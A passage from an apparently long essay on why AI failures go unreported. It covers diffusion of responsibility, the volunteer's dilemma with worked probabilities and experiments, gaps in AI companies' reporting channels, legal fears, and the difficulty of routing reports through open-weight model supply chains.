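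People may also hold back in public but speak up when asked. Ohio State University's *Cyberbystanders* describes a study by Dillon and Bushman in which most students in a chat room did not confront a bully, but judged the bully harshly and tried to pass on that judgment afterwards. The students knew from the start that the researchers would ask them to evaluate the chat monitor.

### Testing diffusion on AI failures

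No published study appears to have varied the size of an audience and counted reports of AI failures. The closest evidence from an open community is Miller's account of ordinary software bugs. Miller often finds threads in which users agree that the latest version of WorldEdit is broken, though nobody has reported the problem. Someone who asks for help hears that the version is "known to be bugged" and installs an older one. When Miller joins a thread and asks for details, the request rarely gets a useful response unless Miller is the first to reply, because everyone else assumes that the original poster has already contacted Miller.

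This looks very much like diffusion of responsibility, but Miller is inferring what users think. Miller also says that very few people like writing bug reports, and a user who finds the task tedious has a motive to believe that someone else has done it.

As in the seizure experiment, people who observe an AI failure usually can't see whether anyone else has reported it, because developers' inboxes are private. A searchable public bug tracker would let them check. But AI failures are often more ambiguous than a man choking and begging for help, so fewer observers will get as far as asking themselves who is responsible. There is also usually no victim in view, so even a lone observer may feel little pressure to act. Nearly all the lone students in New York reported the seizure, which left plenty of room for a crowd to lower the rate. If only 3% of lone observers would report a chatbot's invented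 citation, diffusion of responsibility could lower the rate by at most three percentage points.

The most useful comparison is between diffusion of responsibility and having nobody to report to, since both leave people silent about failures they have recognised. A forum could tell them apart by varying both the displayed number of readers and the reporting link in the planted-failure test, because the share of readers who report should change differently depending on the cause.

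| Cause of silence | Thread shows more readers | Thread has a link to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Falls | Little change |
| Missing recipient | No change | Rises |
| Fear of looking foolish | Falls if reports are public, otherwise no change | Little change |
| Pluralistic ignorance | No change if the replies are the same | Little change |
| Indifference | No change | Little change |

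Reports have to be private for the reader count to be a fair test of diffusion, because otherwise a drop in reporting could come from embarrassment, as in Ng and Clifton's model. The forum also shouldn't announce who is reading, since that may create the feeling of being watched that increased flagging on the simulated food site. At least some threads with each reader count need a working link for reports, because if nobody can find a recipient, nobody will report, however many readers there are.

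Such an experiment would need about 60 readers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in reporting as steep as the fall in replies to Blair and colleagues' e-mails, from 36% to 14%. To detect a fall from 5% to 2.5% with the same chance, it would need about 900 in each group. Only readers who recognised the failure would count, so the forum would need far more visitors.

Existing forum archives provide only weak evidence about diffusion of responsibility. Researchers could check whether threads with more views produce fewer reports per reader, but popular threads tend to be about more striking failures, and later readers may see a reply saying someone has already told the developer.

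Even if the number on the thread made no difference, diffusion could still be occurring, because readers may be thinking of the model's millions of users rather than the forum. A developer could test this with an unreleased model. It could give the same version to a group of 5,000 testers and to enough groups of five to allow a comparison, tell all testers truthfully how large their group is, and compare the share who report the same planted failure.

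## The volunteer's dilemma

An observer can feel fully responsible for reporting a failure and still have a good reason to wait for someone else to do it. Suppose that one report is enough to get a flaw fixed, that the fix helps everyone, and that writing the report takes an hour. Each observer would rather spend the hour than live with the flaw, but would prefer that someone else spend it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this situation as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) and connected it to diffusion of responsibility, since both can end with everyone doing nothing. In the game, this can happen without anyone's sense of duty weakening, because each player may count on another to act.

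### Diekmann's game

In the game, *n* people have seen the same failure, and each decides whether to report it without knowing what the others will do. If at least one person reports, everyone gains *b*, including those who stayed silent. Each person who reports loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If nobody reports, everyone gets nothing.

An observer's best choice depends on what the others do. Staying silent is better if someone else will report, and reporting is better if nobody else will. Diekmann pointed out that this distinguishes the game from other social traps, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating whatever the others do.

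Strangers on a forum usually can't agree on who will report, so we look for an equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone. Here each player must randomise, reporting with the same probability *p*, because if everyone reported, any single player could save *c* by staying silent, and if nobody reported, any single player could gain *b* − *c* by reporting. Players will randomise only if reporting and silence leave them equally well off on average.

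Kwak, Lees and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Helping Behavior in Emergency Evacuations using Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, derive the probability from this indifference. Reporting always pays *b* − *c*. Silence pays *b* if at least one of the other *n* − 1 observers reports, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1). Setting the two equal gives:

*b* − *c* = *b*[1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)]

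(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*b*

*p* = 1 − (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n* − 1))

According to the second line, the probability that all the other observers stay silent is *c*/*b* for each observer. If it were higher, the observer would do better by reporting. The failure goes unreported only if that observer stays silent too, so the probability of total silence is (*c*/*b*)(1 − *p*), or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

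If a report costs a fifth of what each person gains from it, *c*/*b* is 0.2 and the results are as follows.

| Observers | Probability that each reports | Probability that nobody reports | Average number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.164 | 0.167 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.197 | 1.6 |

The average number of reports hardly changes, but the number for any one failure becomes less predictable. A hundred observers will sometimes send four reports about the same failure and sometimes none.

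The probability that nobody reports rises with the number of observers, which fits the economist Mancur Olson's claim, quoted in *Let George Do It*, that larger groups are less likely to provide themselves with even a minimal amount of a collective good. But this probability never exceeds *c*/*b*. Going from ten observers to 100 raises it by only three percentage points, whereas halving the cost of reporting with 100 observers cuts it from 19.7% to 9.8%. Beyond a small group, the cost of reporting relative to its benefit therefore matters more than the number of observers.

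In this equilibrium, each player gets *b* − *c* on average, the same as they would get by always reporting. If *b* is 10 and *c* is 2, a hundred observers get an average total of 800, but they would get 998 if they agreed on one reporter. Almost all of the difference comes from failures that nobody reports, and the small remainder comes from duplicate reports.

### When a report is not worth its cost to anyone

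The volunteer's dilemma rests on the assumption that every observer would report if they were the only one. This assumption is doubtful for many AI failures. Suppose a chatbot's habit of inventing citations affects 10,000 users, a fix would save each of them 5 minutes, and a report takes 20 minutes to write. The report would save the group 50,000 minutes, but whoever wrote it would lose 15 minutes overall, so nobody does.

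Here silence is each user's best choice whatever the others do. This is an ordinary public-good problem, in which everyone would benefit from a report but no individual has enough reason to make one. Having fewer witnesses would not solve it, because even a sole witness would lose 15 by reporting. To find out which problem a community has, researchers could ask what its members do when they know that nobody else has seen a failure.

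People who care about strangers may not have this problem. If an observer values each other user's gain at a thousandth of their own, the report is worth about 55 to them, 5 for themselves and 50 for the other 9,999. That exceeds the cost of 20, so the observer is back in a volunteer's dilemma. For such a person, *b* rises with the number of users a fix would help, while waiting becomes more attractive as the number of other observers grows. These numbers can differ greatly. If three people see a dangerous answer from a model that millions use, the benefit of a report is large and each observer has only two others to leave it to.

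### When everyone knows who will report

The game also has equilibria in which the players behave differently. Suppose everyone expects a member called Ana to report. She does best to report, because otherwise nobody will, and everyone else does best to stay silent. However large the group is, the developer always hears about the failure and only one member has to spend time reporting it.

There are *n* equilibria of this kind, one for each possible reporter. *Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* (Koh, Kumar and Goh, 2024) proves that, in a version of the game where volunteers split the cost, these are the only equilibria in which nobody randomises. Diekmann (1993) observed that players usually can't reach one without coordination. Every member of a forum would prefer an equilibrium in which somebody else is the reporter, and they have no way of knowing who it should be.

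Some players can also never volunteer while the rest randomise, as Kopányi-Peuker (2018) notes in *Yes, I'll do it*. If 98 of a forum's 100 members never report and everyone knows it, the other two are in effect playing the two-person game. With *c*/*b* at 0.2, each reports with probability 0.80. Because each relies on the other, 4% of failures go unreported, whereas none would if one of them were known to report every failure.

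That assumes the known reporter never misses a failure. Suppose Ana misses 15% of failures and the others can't see whether she has reported. Another member who stays silent has an expected loss of 0.15*b*, which is less than *c* when *c*/*b* is 0.2. So nobody else reports, and 15% of failures go unreported, only slightly better than the 19.7% for a hundred strangers with no arrangement.

### Unequal costs, waiting and uncertain numbers

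Reporting takes some observers much less effort than others. A maintainer with an account on the developer's bug tracker may need five minutes, and a newcomer an evening. Oddly, in the equilibrium where both randomise, the newcomer is more likely to report. Let *b* be 10, the maintainer's effort 1 and the newcomer's effort 5. The maintainer is indifferent between reporting and staying silent only if the newcomer stays silent with probability 0.1, and the newcomer is indifferent only if the maintainer stays silent with probability 0.5. The newcomer therefore reports 90% of the time and the maintainer 50%.

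Real people don't seem to behave this way. In Healy and Pate's (2018) experiment with groups of two and six, reviewed by Kopányi-Peuker, people volunteered less often when the cost was higher. Visible differences in cost may make the dilemma easier, because everyone can see that the maintainer is the obvious person to report. On an anonymous forum, though, members often don't know who has the account.

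Observers can also wait and check the next day whether anyone has contacted the developer. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984) and Weesie (1993) modelled players who differ from one another, don't know everything about the others, and can wait as long as they like. In that situation, the people who lose most from delay, or who find it easiest to act, have the strongest reason to act first.

*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) uses a simpler model with a deadline. An observer loses *c* by acting and *d* for each second of delay. Until shortly before the deadline, each observer acts in any given second with probability 1 − (*c*/(*c* + *d*))^(1/(*n* − 1)), where *n* is the number of observers. If *c* is 4 and *d* is 1, two observers each act with a probability of 20% per second, and four observers with a probability of 7%. The chance that anyone acts in a given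 second falls from 36% to 26%. When each observer loses very little by waiting, as with a chatbot error that is merely annoying, everyone can wait a long time, and the thread may disappear from the forum's front page before anybody reports the error.

Observers of an AI failure rarely know how many others have seen it. *Volunteering under population uncertainty* (Hillenbrand and Winter, 2018) showed, in theory and in an experiment, that people volunteer more when they are unsure how many players there are. The chance that there are few others raises their willingness to act by more than the chance that there are many lowers it. With *c*/*b* at 0.2, an observer who knows that there are exactly two others reports with probability 0.55, while one who thinks that one other and three others are equally likely reports with probability 0.64.

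An observer who thinks the chance of being the only witness is greater than *c*/*b* should always report. That could apply to failures in private chats, unless people assume that others have seen them too. On a public forum, an observer who sees a counter showing 500 views knows that there are other witnesses.

### When one report is not enough

The game changes when a developer needs several reports before acting. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (Chen, Gross and Dieckmann, 2013) studies a version in which the group benefits only if at least *k* people volunteer. When *k* is two or more, it becomes an equilibrium for nobody to volunteer, because a lone volunteer would make the effort and achieve nothing.

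With ten observers, a *c*/*b* of 0.2 and a developer who acts only after a second report, the group can settle into either of two stable patterns. In one, each observer reports with probability 0.27, and the developer gets fewer than two reports about 21% of the time. In the other, nobody reports. If *c*/*b* rises above about 0.39, the only stable pattern is the one in which nobody reports.

Chen and colleagues call it a "defection trap" when everyone stays silent, and show that a small reward shared among the volunteers can break it. The first volunteer collects the whole reward until someone else joins, so it has to outweigh the effort of only one report, even if the developer needs several. This result describes a large simulated population in which more successful strategies spread, so it doesn't show how quickly people on a forum would respond to such an offer.

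### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested the game's two main predictions. They mostly find that each person volunteers less in a larger group, as predicted, but they usually don't find the predicted increase in how often larger groups end up with no volunteer.

Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12 for 20 rounds, which gave them time to learn. Each player received 1 if anyone volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did, and volunteering cost 0.2, a quarter of the gain. Individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as predicted, but larger groups more often had at least one volunteer.

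*Application*, a chapter of an online textbook, fits the same data with a model that allows for mistakes. The table compares the model's estimates with the equilibrium. The last column gives the chance that nobody volunteers if people act independently at the estimated rates.

| Group size | Volunteering rate, equilibrium | Volunteering rate, estimated | No volunteer, equilibrium | No volunteer, at estimated rate |
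|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

Kopányi-Peuker tested much larger groups. In laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia, 648 people played once in groups of three, 15, 39 or about 100, for a benefit of €10 and at a cost of €5 or €8. In the group of 103 with the lower cost, the equilibrium rate of volunteering was 0.7%, but 21% volunteered. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, while only 67% of the groups of three had one at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. There was only one group of about 100 at each cost, so their success alone proves little, but some 20 people volunteered where theory predicts fewer than one, which is a large difference.

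The same experiment casts some doubt on the importance of cost. Raising the cost of volunteering from €5 to €8 reduced volunteering from 31% to 20% in groups of three, but had no clear effect in larger groups (21% and 18% in the largest). Other experiments did find an effect, including Healy and Pate's and, in groups of nine, one by Otsubo and Rapoport (2008) that Kopányi-Peuker cites.

The volunteers in these experiments benefited from their own action, but Campos-Mercade studied people who could gain nothing by helping except the knowledge that they had helped. Eighty people at the University of Copenhagen each played a bystander or a victim. A victim started each round with 20 points and lost one every second until a bystander stepped in, which cost the helper 4 points, or one Danish krone. In the first seven rounds, the bystanders chose in advance how many seconds they would wait for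 someone else to help.

| Bystanders in the group | Chose to help at once | Chose never to help | Victims who got help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 18% | 29% | 93% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% | 98% |

Bystanders in larger groups mainly delayed helping, and refusals rose much less. Campos-Mercade takes this as evidence that people were waiting strategically, reasoning that people who felt less responsible would have refused rather than delayed. The design also rules out pluralistic ignorance, since everyone knew exactly what the victim was losing. The evidence against diffusion of responsibility is weaker, because someone who feels only partly responsible may still help, but only as a last resort. A few bystanders chose to help after 16 seconds or more, when helping cost them at least as much as it saved the victim. Campos-Mercade suggests that they wanted to avoid seeing themselves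 as people who never help.

Victims also got help sooner on average when there were more bystanders (after 3.2 seconds with four and 5.6 with one), but these differences could have been due to chance. The results were similar when the bystanders played seven more rounds in real time.

### Why larger groups do better than predicted

Mistakes explain part of the gap. *Application* fits a model in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes pick the worse one, especially when the payoffs are nearly equal. These mistakes pull volunteering rates towards 50%. In a pair, where the equilibrium rate is 75%, they make silence more likely. In a group of 12, where the equilibrium rate is 12%, they add volunteers, and one accidental volunteer is enough for the whole group.

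People also differ in their willingness to help, and about 30% of the bystanders in Copenhagen consistently refused, even when alone. If refusers are spread at random, a lone bystander is a refuser 30% of the time, two bystanders are both refusers 9% of the time, and four are all refusers 0.8% of the time. These figures are close to the share of victims who got no help. Some people enjoy being the one who helps, as 15% to 36% of participants did in an experiment by Bergstrom and others. Campos-Mercade considered whether this explained why the larger groups succeeded, but it can't be the main reason in Copenhagen, because no bystander there always helped at once.

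Ginzburg (2025), in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks*, offers another explanation, which is that volunteering takes effort and may still fail. Players may have to concentrate or remember to act, and a larger group can do better or worse depending on how effort affects the chance of success. In Ginzburg's main model, people look for a fact and share it if they find it. Adding connections between them makes them better informed about facts that tend to turn up quickly, but worse informed about facts that take long work to find. If reporting is similar, a large forum should be good at reporting a failure that anyone can show with a screenshot, and bad at reporting one that takes a weekend to reproduce.

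Evidence from outside the standard game is similar. *Procedurally Rational Volunteers* discusses a request that, as with Blair and colleagues' e-mails, people answered less often when it had five recipients (45%) than when it had one (57%). At those rates, the request is still more likely to get at least one reply when it goes to five people. In *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, people who could give money to a stranger gave less when others could give too, but the stranger still ended up with more.

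Campos-Mercade concludes that someone in need should prefer a small group if almost everyone is willing to help, and a large one if many are not. A companion paper, *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (2020), develops the same idea. Open communities are probably the second case. Suppose that only one observer in 100 would report a failure if nobody else did, that *c*/*b* is 0.2 for these willing observers, and that nobody can tell who they are. With ten observers, the probability that nobody reports is 90%, because usually none of them is willing. With 100 observers, it falls to 37%. It reaches 20% at about 160 observers and stays there, because in larger groups the willing observers start to rely on one another. In this example, the volunteer's dilemma therefore explains unreported failures only in groups of more than about 160.

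Volunteering in the experiments was easier than reporting an AI failure usually is. Players could volunteer with a click, and they knew that there was a problem, what it would cost to solve, and that one volunteer was enough. A forum member may know none of these things, and may have to spend an evening writing a report that nobody reads.

### What each remedy changes

The game has three quantities that a remedy can change, *c*, *b* and *n*, and a remedy can also tell people who will act.

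| Remedy | What it changes | Effect in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | Lowers the net *c* by the payment a reporter expects | Silence falls with *c*/*b*, and a public-good problem can become a volunteer's dilemma |
| Incident database | Lowers *c* by making a recipient easier to find, and shows who has already acted if entries are public | Silence falls, and there are fewer duplicates |
| Mandatory reporting | Makes silence costly for people with the duty, which works like a lower *c* | The same as a bounty of equal size, if the penalty is credible |
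| Designated reporter | Tells everyone who will act | Silence depends on one person's reliability, whatever the size of the crowd |
| Evidence that reports lead to fixes | Raises *b* | Silence falls with *c*/*b* |
| Smaller groups, or a request to one person | Lowers *n* | A large effect only in very small groups of willing people |

A bounty reduces *c* because only the reporter receives it, while everyone receives *b*. A small increase in the bounty can sharply change how often a flaw is reported. Suppose that all 10,000 users in the earlier example have seen the flaw, with a cost of 20 and a benefit of 5 each. A bounty of 10 for each reporter leaves a net cost of 10, which still exceeds the benefit, so nobody reports. At 16, the net cost is 4 and the users are in a volunteer's dilemma, but *c*/*b* is 0.8, so the flaw goes unreported 80% of the time. At 19, that falls to 20%. Above 20,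 everyone who saw the flaw profits from reporting it, and the developer may receive 10,000 reports of the same flaw.

An expected penalty of 19 for staying silent would have the same effect as a bounty of 19. But the authority would have to know who had seen the failure, which is hard to establish on a forum that anyone can read without logging in.

A designated reporter also needs *b* to be larger than *c*, or to be paid for the work. If each report would leave that person 15 worse off, naming them does not make reporting an equilibrium.

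The benefit also depends on what the developer does with a report. Suppose a fix is worth 10 to each observer and a report costs 2, but observers believe that the developer fixes only one reported failure in four. A report is then worth 2.5 to each of them on average, so *c*/*b* rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the chance that nobody in a large crowd reports the failure rises from about 20% to 80%. If the developer always acted on reports, increasing the crowd from two people to a million would raise that chance only from 4% to 20%.

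## What a report costs and who receives it

The volunteer's dilemma represents the whole burden of reporting as a single number. For an AI failure, that burden can include finding someone who accepts the report, gathering proof, taking a legal risk and then hearing nothing back. This suggests a rival explanation for silence. An observer who expects an evening of work and no reply may give up whether they are the only witness or 500 others are watching.

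### Which companies accept reports about AI

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 companies that build AI products handle reports of vulnerabilities from outsiders. They looked for each company's policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies (36%), not even a security email address. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Only 8% of companies that make the underlying models had no channel, compared with 68% of companies selling platforms for data science and machine learning.

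Some companies' policies list which AI problems they will and won't accept reports about. Piao and colleagues counted these policy statements, so the percentages below are shares of the statements about each problem, not of the 264 companies.

| Problem | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (text that smuggles instructions to a model) | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
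| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

In places, the study's text also gives 42% for harmful output and 17% for hallucination, but its counts don't support those figures. Either way, the numbers are tiny. Only one of the 264 companies promised to accept reports of hallucinations.

Eight companies excluded AI problems because they saw no demonstrable impact, seven because the behaviour was expected, and five because nobody could reproduce it reliably. Google objected to including jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. These reasons make sense for a security team, whose job is to find defects that engineers can repair, but they rule out much of what an ordinary user is likely to see.

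Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. Large companies' policies emphasized model theft and inputs crafted to fool a model, which together accounted for less than 10% of incidents.

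The real gap may be smaller, because the database relies on news coverage, and journalists are more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about a security hole that engineers fixed quietly. Eight companies, including OpenAI and GitHub, also take reports of AI problems outside their security policies, through a separate form or address, but offer no reward for them. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has fixed a prompt injection flaw even though its policy doesn't mention AI, but someone reading that policy couldn't tell that the company would act.

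Many of the AI researchers consulted for *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, so a member of a hobby forum is even less likely to know. The paper drew on 49 experts and compared 12 reporting systems. The forms had between four and 20 required fields, and only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) adds that some model developers have no channel for users to report harm, and that existing forms don't always record what the harm was.

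### The work of proving a failure

Because a model's answers vary, a failure can be hard to reproduce. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular question one time in ten. An observer must ask the question 29 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer again. If the dangerous answer appears one time in a hundred, the observer must ask 299 times. A developer who receives the report and tries the one-in-ten question five times has a 59% chance of seeing only safe answers, and may then close the report.

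AI tools can take over some of this work. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of bug reports on GitHub, found that reports were more often valid when people had used AI to help reproduce or diagnose the bug. But maintainers rejected 23.5% of AI-generated reproducers, which are meant to trigger the bug on demand, compared with 5.1% of other reproducers. So some of the effort an observer saves may fall on the maintainer instead.

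The observer also has to rule out a mistake of their own. *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who complained that a model gave only curt answers such as "28 Kilometer". The user's prompt template contained only background text and the question, so the model had no instruction to say more. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that, to separate such cases from real flaws, they need to know the model, its version and how the person reached it, for example through a website or another company's product. Most forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to free text.

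The best evidence is usually the conversation itself, which may contain someone's medical history or their employer's code. Removing the private parts can remove whatever triggered the failure. With a hosted chatbot, the observer could send an identifier that lets the developer find the conversation in its own logs, and several developers asked Longpre and colleagues for a better way to collect these identifiers. Keeping sexual images of children, real or generated, can be a crime even when they are evidence, and few of the reporting forms warn people about this.

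### Terms of service and legal threats

Someone who sees a failure by accident usually hasn't broken any rules, but may break one by trying to reproduce it. A person who asks a chatbot 29 times for instructions it should refuse to give looks just like someone trying to misuse it. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* describes AI companies blocking safety research with restrictive terms of service or by suspending researchers who reported flaws. None of the seven leading developers it covers offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

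Evidence on fear of legal action comes mostly from security researchers. In 2016, the Awareness and Adoption Group, convened by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), surveyed 414 of them. According to its report, *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*, 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a vulnerability. Yet 92% generally coordinated with the company or a third party, and only 4% typically kept what they found to themselves. The group concluded that legal fear was "not a barrier per se", though it might change how people disclosed.

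The survey may have missed people who had been scared off altogether, because the group expected its respondents to lean towards those who had dealt with disclosure before. Only 17% of respondents described themselves as accidental finders, the category most like forum members who come across an AI failure.

A more recent survey, *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), found a similar mix of fear and persistence among 90 security researchers and 22 journalists, who were also self-selected. About half had received a legal threat, and 63% of those did not retract or change their work. But 44% of all respondents said that fear of threats, including threats from criminals, had affected what they did. Some had dropped a story or line of research because of harassment or threats, and fear influenced the decisions of some who had never been threatened.

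Companies can reduce this fear by promising a safe harbor. In Piao and colleagues' sample, two thirds of the policies that mention AI contain some form of this promise, compared with 18% of the others. In January 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbor for AI testing. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith researchers, to exempt them from some terms of service, and to support them if someone else takes legal action. HackerOne thought this was necessary because the US Justice Department's 2022 policy of no longer prosecuting good-faith security research "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to HackerOne's chief legal officer (CyberScoop, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*).

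The new safe harbor is voluntary and covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A developer's promise therefore doesn't protect someone who tests another company's app built on the developer's model. The safe harbor also does little for forum members who have never considered that they might be sued. The likely hassle and the lack of a reply probably matter more to them.

### Silence after reporting

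In the NTIA group's survey, 95% of researchers expected the company to tell them when it had fixed the problem, but only 58% had received such a notice. In return for a report, 70% expected regular communication and 15% expected payment. More than a quarter had published a vulnerability because the company missed a deadline for responding.

In Piao and colleagues' sample, 65% of the policies that mention AI say how quickly the company will respond, compared with 31% of the others. These figures don't show whether companies respond as quickly as they promise. On GitHub, *Copilot or Culprit?* found that 96 of 160 reports of AI-discovered bugs that closed within 90 days had no clear verdict. Those reports may have been unusually poor, but a person who gets no verdict can't tell whether the report was wrong, a duplicate or unread, and has less reason to write another.

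### Why open-weight models are harder

The developer of a hosted chatbot can search its logs for a failure a user reports. When people download an open-weight model and run it themselves, the developer sees none of their conversations. These users may also have fine-tuned the model (trained it further on their own examples), compressed it to fit a smaller computer or changed its standing instructions. The failure could come from the original model or from any of these changes, so responsibility is split among the developer, the person who fine-tuned the model, the site that hosts it and the company that built an application on it.

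Open weights make some parts of reporting easier. Anyone can keep an exact copy of the model and repeat a test a year later, whereas a company may have changed its hosted chatbot by then. Testers who run the model themselves also don't risk losing a chatbot account.

Hugging Face users can post on a model's page, where its maintainer may see the message. Liu and colleagues read 662 discussion threads on the pages of 38 popular models. The most common subject, with 85 threads, was getting permission to download a model. Another 53 threads were about output quality, 22 about clearly abnormal outputs and 14 about other bugs. Only two raised bias, and two complained about moderation, mostly that it was too strict. People seem to use these pages mainly to get a model working. Those who encounter biased answers may be using an app and never see the page.

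Security problems get much more discussion. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2025) used a trained classifier, which labelled 312,868 posts on Hugging Face and GitHub as being about security. Only 320 of them, about 0.1%, were linked to an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Many of the posts wouldn't qualify for an entry, so this isn't a reporting rate. In a sample the researchers checked, 13% of the posts weren't about security, and the most common problem among the rest was incompatible software.

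Nguyen and colleagues coded a sample of 753 genuine security posts and found 164 mentions of problems with a model's inputs or outputs, but only 33 mentions of remedies for them. So even posts that reach the right people may not lead to a fix. Fine-tuned models also had fewer security posts than base models, with 1.69 per model compared with 2.55. Google's gemma-2b had 80 discussions of all kinds, and one fine-tuned version of it had three. The difference may just reflect how many people use each model. In Liu and colleagues' sample, one popular model maintained by a community member accounted for 31 of the 53 threads about output quality.

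A post also needs someone to read it, and *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community* (2024) found that most of the people and organisations that provide models were absent from the site's forums.

### One wrong answer and its possible recipients

Suppose a large developer releases an open-weight model, a volunteer fine-tunes it on posts by pet owners, and a small company uses the result in a pet-care app. Mira, a member of a cat forum, asks the app how much paracetamol to give her cat, and it names a dose. No dose of paracetamol is safe for cats. Mira knows this, so the cat is unharmed and the event is a near miss. When she repeats the question, the app names a dose about one time in ten.

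The app maker is the obvious recipient, because it may have a log of the conversation and could block the answer the same day. But it may have no reporting channel, or only a security policy that doesn't cover wrong answers. Even if it adds a filter, other products using the same model will keep recommending paracetamol. Unless the app maker says which model it uses, Mira can't report the failure to whoever developed or supplied the model.

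If she does learn the model's name, she can post on its page. The volunteer could correct the training examples, but may have moved on to another project months ago. The hosting site could add a warning or remove the model, but it can't repair the model or recall copies people have already downloaded. Its staff would also have to decide whether to remove a model for answering a single question badly one time in ten.

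If the flaw is in the original model, its developer could do the most good, since many other fine-tuned versions may share the flaw. The developer will want to know whether the original model makes the same mistake, and to test that, Mira needs a computer powerful enough to run the model and sometimes permission to download it. One user in Liu and colleagues' sample had been waiting three days for access to a Llama 4 model. Even if Mira asks the original model 30 times and gets 30 safe answers, the model's true failure rate could be as high as 9.5% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), almost the same as the app's. The developer could reasonably send her back to the volunteer.

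Several outside organisations also take reports about any company's AI. The table shows what each accepts and how many fields its form requires, according to Longpre and colleagues. The last column is an inference from those rules.

| Recipient | Accepts | Required fields | Likely result for Mira |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities | 13 | Declined, since nobody's security is at risk |
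| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | 18–20 | Declined for the same reason |
| 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug bounty | Vulnerabilities and hazards; incidents only if already reported | 9 | Uncertain |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | Recorded as a hazard |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | Possibly recorded |
| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 | Unlikely to be recorded without news coverage |
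| AIAAIC, another public database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 9 | Possibly recorded |

Mira would have to complete 37 required fields to try the last four organisations, none of which can change the model. A public authority may not help either, since the frontier AI laws in New York and California put duties only on model developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Her report is most likely to stall with the app maker, because she depends on them to tell her which model failed. If it gets further, it will probably stall over whose change caused the failure.

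### Reporting along the whole chain

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo on New York's new law, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that reporting should span the whole chain of organisations that put a model into use, because developers of open-weight models can't easily observe incidents. They also call for infrastructure that makes reporting easier and for common standards on what an incident report should contain.

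Wei and Heim cite pesticide incident reporting as a precedent. Farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and laboratories may each see part of the harm, and the United States collects reports from all of them through many linked systems. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need something similar because knowledge of AI incidents is just as scattered.

In Mira's case, the app maker could add the model's name and settings to her report and pass it on. Pages on Hugging Face have a field for the base model, which Nguyen and colleagues used to tell original models from derived ones, so the host could often identify the developer without asking her. But a report can get lost at every handover. If reports have to pass through three organisations and each forwards 80% of what it receives, about half get through all three.

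Sending a copy to everyone at once would avoid those losses. Longpre and colleagues built a tool, FLARE-AI, whose form has six required fields and lets the reporter choose several recipients. They have not yet measured whether it increases reporting, and they leave for future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuning. But when several organisations receive the same report, each can assume that another is dealing with the problem. Any common standard would therefore need to settle which one investigates first and which one replies to Mira.

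## How software vulnerabilities are disclosed

Security researchers have a common procedure that settles who investigates a flaw, who replies to the person who found it and when the public hears about it. Open communities also depend on people reporting flaws, because the person who notices a problem is often not the person who can fix it. The programmer Eric Raymond's claim that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" assumes that the first person tells the second. Raymond called this claim Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. *How many eyeballs does a bug need?* (Datta, Sarkar and colleagues, 2014) quotes a longer version, in which a project with enough testers and developers will quickly pin down almost every problem and somebody will see the fix.

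### Do many eyes find bugs?

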